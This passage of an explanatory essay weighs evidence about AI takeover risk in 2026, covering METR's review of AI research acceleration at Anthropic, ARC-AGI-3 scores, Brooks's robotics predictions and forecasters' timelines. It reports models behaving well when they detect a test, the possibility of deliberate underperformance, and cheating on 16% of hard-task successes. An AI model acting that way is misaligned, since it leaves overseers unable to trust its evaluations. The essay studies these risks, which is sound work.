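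This is a much bigger problem for tests of propensity than for tests of capability. A model that detects a test can easily behave well, but detection doesn't help it solve a problem beyond its ability. It distorts a capability test only if the model also fails deliberately and convincingly, across many tasks and through any fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that a leading model has done this on a large scale. But if the OpenAI researcher is right about behaviour, evaluators will need to rely even more on capability limits while they are running out of tests that the models fail.

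### Unreleased models and missing evidence

Outsiders can only test the systems that companies let them use. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which it rated slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that Anthropic has no plans to release it. An assessment based on public models would have missed the company's strongest one. Unreleased models can still do harm, as OpenAI's internal research model did in July.

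Evaluators' conclusions also lag behind the newest models. METR's review of 5 November covered models from 15 July or earlier. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they doubled between those dates.

Evaluators' access is improving. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, and that it would have no veto over their published risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto or cut their review, though it did neither.

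Greater access came with more redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared alongside the November review. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, especially for anyone who thinks AI is moving too fast, but it means readers have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible readings.

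Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this is the wrong basis for safety standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published in September, Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to seize control, and that companies' claims are too vague to verify. Cotra wants evaluators to publish enough for outsiders to form their own views. The agreement among the verdicts in the table is weaker evidence than five independent confirmations would be, because two of the verdicts review Anthropic's own argument and much of the evidence comes from the companies.

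### Tests that exaggerate

Capability tests can also make AI look more dangerous than it is in use. Hacking tests normally run without the safeguards that come with released models, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) confirms. An ordinary customer who asked for the same attack would often get a refusal. Test tasks also tend to be tidier than real work, where agents fail more often. According to URIBurner's summary of METR's spring report, 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. Undetected cheating makes a model look better at the task than it is, although finding a way to cheat is also an ability.

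Companies may have a commercial reason to make their models sound powerful. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics accused it of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. That is a good reason to doubt that Mythos was far ahead of other models, but it doesn't show that either model was harmless. By the end of July, both companies had disclosed that their models had broken into real systems.

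Tests with the safeguards switched off give a poor estimate of how much harm today's products will do, because most people use them with the safeguards on. But they suit an argument that a system is incapable of harm, which has to hold even if the safeguards fail, somebody steals the model, or the developer runs it without them. Safeguard failures can last a long time. Anthropic's August report disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not covered its contractors' conversations for eleven months, and that the company had not noticed.

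## What present limits say about future risk

The evaluators judged existing systems. Whether those systems' failures are reassuring about later ones depends on how far ahead one looks and how fast each limit has been changing.

### Weakness as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after seeing evidence, shows how much a present weakness should count. Let $D$ be the claim that AI becomes able to take over by some date, and $W$ the observation that AI is weak today. Then

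$$P(D\mid W)=\frac{P(W\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(W\mid D)\,P(D)+P(W\mid\text{not }D)\,P(\text{not }D)}.$$

Weakness today is evidence against $D$ only if it is more likely when $D$ is false than when $D$ is true. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI becomes dangerous within 20 years. AI that will be dangerous in 2046 could easily be weak in 2026, and so could AI that never becomes dangerous. If weakness today has a probability of 0.99 in the first case and 1 in the second, the estimate falls to

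$$\frac{0.99\times0.2}{0.99\times0.2+1\times0.8}\approx 19.8\%.$$

A robot's failure to load a washing machine should barely change an estimate of long-term risk, but it matters more for an estimate of danger within a year. AI that close to taking over should already be doing most of what a takeover requires, so weakness today would be surprising. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of danger within a year, and thinks the probability of seeing such weakness is 0.3 if the danger is that close and 0.99 if it isn't. Seeing the robot fail should then lower their estimate from 10% to about 3%.

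Robots' trouble with laundry is weak evidence about takeover risk, even for next year, if the worry is an AI that works through computers and human helpers. AI agents' unreliability over long tasks is much better evidence because it affects every route to takeover. Anyone who knew about the robots' limits when they put the risk at 20% has already accounted for them, and lowering the estimate for that reason would count the same evidence twice.

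The speed at which robots and AI systems are improving can be better evidence about future risk than their present abilities. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance of danger within five years, and thinks rapid progress now is 90% likely if the danger is coming and 50% likely if it isn't. Seeing rapid progress raises their estimate to 31%. If they think a year of almost no progress is 10% likely if the danger is coming and 50% likely if it isn't, seeing such a year lowers their estimate from 20% to about 5%. So it makes sense to look at which limits have changed.

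### A test that models learned to pass within months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to test how well a system learns something new. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, leading AI models scored under 1%, which looked like good evidence that they couldn't handle unfamiliar situations.

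*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that the position changed within six months. The later scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| System | Scores known by | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models at launch | March 2026 | Under 1% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
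| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | Not reported |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chose to write. The adapted setup keeps the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses it when the record gets long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, using the adapted setup, completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public ranking had got past the first. The standard test had therefore hidden some of what the model could do, which is another example of the elicitation problem.

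The scores don't show how much more capable the models became. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI ability has units of equal size. A student who gets six questions right is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but not 50% better. A score near zero also rarely means complete inability, so the March models may have been closer to success than they looked. If Lewis is right, the ranking of models mostly holds, but claims about how much models improved are unreliable.

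Even so, the result is evidence against the view that AI can only cope with situations it has read about. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. However, the games are simple worlds with fixed rules, where a mistake wastes only a move and nobody is trying to catch the player.

Scores also rose quickly on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series. Faisal reports that the best entry in its annual contest scored 24% in 2025 and 91% in 2026. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. This pattern could mean that every test so far has missed what matters about intelligence, or that testers are running out of things to test, and both seem partly true.

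### Forecasts that failed

Driverless cars and household robots have the opposite record. Brooks, who argues that humanoids lack the touch data they need, published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. In the summer of 2026, he judged the last of the predictions dated before 2030 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

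| Prediction made in 2018 | No earlier than | Position in mid-2026, according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and should reach ten in 2026 |
| A robot that gives old people several kinds of physical help, such as getting out of bed and washing | 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one kind |
| Robots in service that carry a parcel from a vehicle into a house | 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
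| A robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product | No laboratory demonstration |

Readers in 2018 thought Brooks's predictions were very pessimistic, but he now thinks they were slightly too optimistic. The executives he was answering made far less accurate predictions. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) mentions the head of a humanoid robot company who expects to have robots in 10% of American households by 2030. He says no technology has ever spread that fast.

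The scorecard is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it looks. A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event happens early, so an event that never happens counts as a success. Brooks also marks his own work and sometimes has to decide what counts. For example, he doesn't consider Waymo's cars fully driverless because remote staff advise them when they get stuck, although he relaxed that rule for the 50-city prediction. But these flaws don't strengthen the optimists' case. When Brooks set a latest date, he was sometimes too optimistic himself, as when he predicted that some city would reserve a large area for driverless cars by 2031.

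Brooks has judged language models less well than robots. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027. He was right, but admits he had no idea what it would be. In January 2026 he wrote that a language model's mechanism produces something that sounds like an answer, but by November models had produced proofs that passed the proof checker Lean.

Brooks attributes the failures to people confusing research, hype, deployment and economic change, which all move at different speeds. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 shows what slows deployment. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign, and they crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But they sometimes asked a person to confirm, the requests piled up faster than staff could answer, and stationary cars blocked the junctions. Cars that can handle nearly every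 situation still need people for the rest, and an AI attempting a takeover couldn't get that kind of help from its developer.

Researchers have been promising human-level AI since the 1950s. Their failed predictions give some reason to doubt that it will arrive, though less than it may seem, and more reason to doubt the people who made them. Suppose someone once gave a 50% chance that such AI would never come and spread the other 50% evenly over the next 50 years. After 20 years without it, the chance of "never" should rise to 62.5%. The chance that it arrives in the following decade should also rise, from 10% to 12.5%, because the early dates have been ruled out.

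Whether the record on ARC-AGI-3 or the record on driving is the better guide depends on the ability. Finding security holes resembles ARC-AGI-3, where failed attempts do little harm. Keeping a power station running without people resembles driving, and recruiting helpers lies somewhere in between.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

Past trends would be a poor guide if AI began to speed up AI research. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 investigating whether this was happening. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

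METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that the pace of progress has about doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

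METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the present acceleration, which started in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration now, and thinks other factors influenced its start. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life".

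AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is slightly broader than the finding, which concerns well-specified tasks, the kind on which AI has been improving fastest.

METR's evaluators seem to have found more acceleration than they hoped for or expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz adds that outsiders could miss the acceleration because the public models alone show a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. It is clearer once the unreleased models are included.

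### From progress to labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who did not work on this study, gives a three-step argument that a doubling of progress is a bigger change than it sounds.

Developers improve models by using more computation in training and by finding better methods, which make each unit of computation count for more. If $g_C$ is the growth rate of training computation and $g_M$ the growth rate from better methods, capability grows at $g_C+g_M$. Computation has not sped up, so the methods have to supply all the acceleration. To double the total, their growth rate must rise by a factor of

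$$\frac{2(g_C+g_M)-g_C}{g_M}=2+\frac{g_C}{g_M}.$$

The factor is 3 if computation and methods previously contributed equally, and 2.5 if computation contributed half as much as methods. Cotra puts it at 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

The next step concerns where better methods come from. Researchers have ideas and then need computers to test them. Cotra assumes that the two inputs are equally important, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to $\sqrt{L\times K}$, where $L$ is research labour and $K$ is computation for experiments. If $K$ stays on its old path, making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast requires

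$$2^2\ \text{to}\ 3^2 = 4\ \text{to}\ 9$$

times as much labour as there would otherwise have been. Finally, fast progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the gain may have reached about tenfold. It would be as if each researcher at Anthropic lived through ten days for every day outside.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain from AI at about twelvefold. Cotra finds the match striking, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI has improved enormously since then, but people may not have become better at estimating its effect on them.

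The tenfold figure is also very sensitive to its assumptions. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 in the formula instead of 0.5, making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast would take only 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour. With an exponent of 0.3, it would take 10 to 39 times as much, which is hard to believe. If progress had sped up only 1.3-fold, with 80% of the gain due to AI, about twice the labour would be enough. The derivation soundly shows that labour must have risen by more than progress did, but it can't determine by how much.

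### Bottlenecks and hidden evidence

For AI progress to run away, each improvement has to cause a larger one. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into stages and says how the study changed his view of each:

1. More capable models supply more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed.
2. More labour produces more total research effort, unless a shortage of computers for experiments holds it back. He considers this link stronger than before, but still doubtful.
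3. More effort produces more capable models. He thinks this is slightly stronger than he had believed.

As a rough illustration, suppose each round of improvement leads to another that is 0.75 times as large. A 10% gain then brings a further 7.5%, then 5.6%, and the gains add up to 40% before they fade out. If each round is instead 1.2 times as large as the last, the gains keep growing. The outcome depends on whether this ratio is above or below 1, which a single measurement of the speed so far can't show.

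Some economists have argued that extra labour would achieve little without extra computation. Davidson says the study rules out the strong version of this view, because progress has roughly doubled while computation stayed on its earlier trend. But a shortage of computation could still slow progress later. Some methods may also work only in very large models, in which case even clever researchers would have to wait for larger computers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's details on bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this.

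Davidson concludes that an explosion "still could go either way". Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects it to become two or three times faster once AI automates the research, and he thinks people couldn't handle that pace either.

The doubling itself is open to doubt. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and it drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests this drop may have occurred because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. The models' scores are also close to the tests' maximum, where measurement is harder.

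Lewis objects to the index itself, which turns benchmark scores into units of ability by assuming a particular curve. A different curve would change the distances between models. People also design new benchmarks to separate the latest models, so a change in the tests can look like a change in AI. On this view, "twice as fast" describes the index rather than AI itself. METR's unpublished evidence would answer this objection if it matched the index's result.

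METR disclosed that a member of its team had a conflict of interest, having discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

Some acceleration seems very likely, and a doubling seems plausible. The main cause of any acceleration is less certain, because the public can't read METR's reasons for crediting AI.

### Whether robots would speed up too

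METR's study doesn't cover robots. AI that does research could certainly help with their software, for instance by designing better training methods and simulators.

The difficulty is that robots need physical trials. Cotra's formula gives a feel for how much this matters. Suppose progress in robotics depended on labour with an exponent of 0.2 and on physical trials with an exponent of 0.8. Ten times the labour would then speed it up by only

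$$10^{0.2}\approx 1.6$$

times if the number of trials stayed the same. With equal exponents, the gain would be 3.2-fold. Nobody knows the real exponents, and good simulators would reduce the need for trials, though less for handling objects than for walking.

Epoch AI found a hint of the same problem in software. Three of the four measures it studied in April 2026 showed a clear acceleration. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that allows a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. A robot in a home kitchen also gets few attempts. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on restricted conditions like WeirdML's, though it had little early data for this index.

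Makers are quickly increasing robot production, and more robots would allow more trials. An AI research boom could therefore enable robots to repair a data centre sooner. But robots are unlikely to improve as fast as programs that write programs, because engineers have to run a robot hand until it wears out to learn how long it lasts.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric power, because owners first had to redesign buildings and working habits. In dangerous settings, such as hospitals, law and caution slow adoption further.

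Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that people dominate the planet because of their tools and institutions, and that AI tools will make people more powerful. The risk depends on how much power an AI has, which people can limit with monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs, much as they limit other dangerous systems. They recommend prioritizing society's resilience over trying to stop one catastrophic scenario.

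Driverless cars support the argument that AI will be adopted slowly, and so does the gap between benchmark scores and real work. The argument fits AI companies less well, because Anthropic and OpenAI adopt new models in their own research almost at once, without waiting for hospitals or regulators. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face had no customers. Slow adoption outside the companies would delay a gradual handover of control to AI much more than it would delay a seizure of control through computers.

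Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. AI has since raised far more in donations than professional canvassers, but a small gift to charity is hardly the kind of act against self-interest they meant, so the prediction stands for now.

### LeCun's case against language models

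Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level AI. He says they lack lasting memory, an understanding of the physical world, and the ability to reason and plan. He wants systems that learn mainly from video and other sensory data and make abstract predictions about what will happen rather than predict every pixel.

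One of his arguments is about data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain roughly two million bytes a second, the child has received

$$16{,}000\times3{,}600\times2{,}000{,}000\approx 10^{14}\ \text{bytes},$$

about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The child got it in four years, and nearly all of it was about the physical world. This helps to explain why models can prove theorems but struggle with dishes. It doesn't show that the missing knowledge is necessary for everything. A blind child receives almost none of those bytes and still learns to reason and plan.

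Evidence from 2026 counts against the broadest form of LeCun's claim. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game's state and plan moves. Those rules are a model of a world, though a very small and tidy one. LeCun's position on physical skill has held up much better.

LeCun's view is also less reassuring about the long run than it may sound, because he thinks human-level AI is possible and is trying to build it using a different approach. If he is right, the danger depends on when that approach succeeds and whether the resulting systems obey the goals people set for them. He expects that they will.

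### What forecasters expect

People who extrapolate trends have changed their forecast dates a lot in the past year. The best-known group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its later forecasts appear in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

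| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | A scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coding in the early 2030s, superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
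| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; a 35–65% chance, before 2028, of AI that can do all white-collar work |

The rows use different milestones, so they don't form a single series. A "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly an AI that a company would keep over all its human researchers if it had to choose. The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

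Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, and this group has revised its forecasts in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But forecasts that move by years within months can't be very precise.

The November change rests heavily on METR's study, which Lifland and colleagues interpret as showing a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned less than a 4% chance to that much acceleration by November. Such a surprising result could mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong, and they mostly concluded that it was the model. They support the new dates with several methods, which give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. But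 the methods rely on much of the same evidence about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Surveys of researchers give later dates, and the results depend heavily on wording. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those it contacted. It asked some of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others nearly the same question, when machines could fully take over every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later.

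The survey also asked about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. Another version asked about the chance of this happening because people could not control AI. Its median was 10%, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered each version, and many had probably never thought hard about the question. The answers show that concern was common among researchers, but they don't measure the risk itself, and they predate the events of 2026.

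In a 2016 survey by some of the same researchers, the median respondent expected AI to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within about six years, but to take more than 40 to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. Ten years later, AI has proved such theorems, and robots still fold most clothes far more slowly than people do. Experts had the order backwards, which is a good reason not to treat trouble with laundry as a sign of how far AI has to go.

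Professional forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with excellent forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. It did so in July 2025. The same forecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the experts put it at 3%. The Olympiad result suggests that the forecasters' low extinction estimate relied partly on expecting slower progress, though it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

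### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015, the AI researcher Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. People haven't landed there yet. Problems that far away are hard to study, and working on them takes time away from addressing the harms that AI causes now.

Ng's position was reasonable in 2015, when no AI agent was capable enough to need restraining. Some safety research at the time dealt with imaginary systems quite unlike language models, which supports his point about premature work. But overpopulation on Mars would come with centuries of warning. A colony of 1,000 people that grew by 2% a year would take about 700 years to reach a billion. METR's time horizons have lately doubled every 3.6 months, and at that rate they would grow by the same factor of a million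 in six years. The trend may well stop before then, but anyone who relies on having plenty of warning is assuming that it will.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell instead compares the situation to a plan to move all of humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe when they get there. AI companies are openly trying to build AI that surpasses people. On this view, when to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes, and there is still time because today's systems are weak.

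Preparation can take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force 40 months later, in August 2024. At METR's latest rate, time horizons would double eleven times in 40 months. Waiting until AI is plainly dangerous makes sense only if people can then respond faster than the EU did with the AI Act.

How much to do now is a harder question, because some measures have much greater drawbacks than others. Better security at AI companies and closer monitoring of agents would have helped in July 2026, so they are worth having even if takeover never becomes possible. Narayanan and Kapoor could support both. Lifland and colleagues go further and want the whole industry to stop or greatly slow down, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe and could have one in 2027. A pause would delay any benefits from the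 next models, in medicine for example, and a country that paused alone might fall behind. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving next year has a much stronger reason to accept those drawbacks than someone who puts the chance at 1%. Most of the evidence that could bring their estimates closer together is in the part of METR's study that Anthropic redacted.
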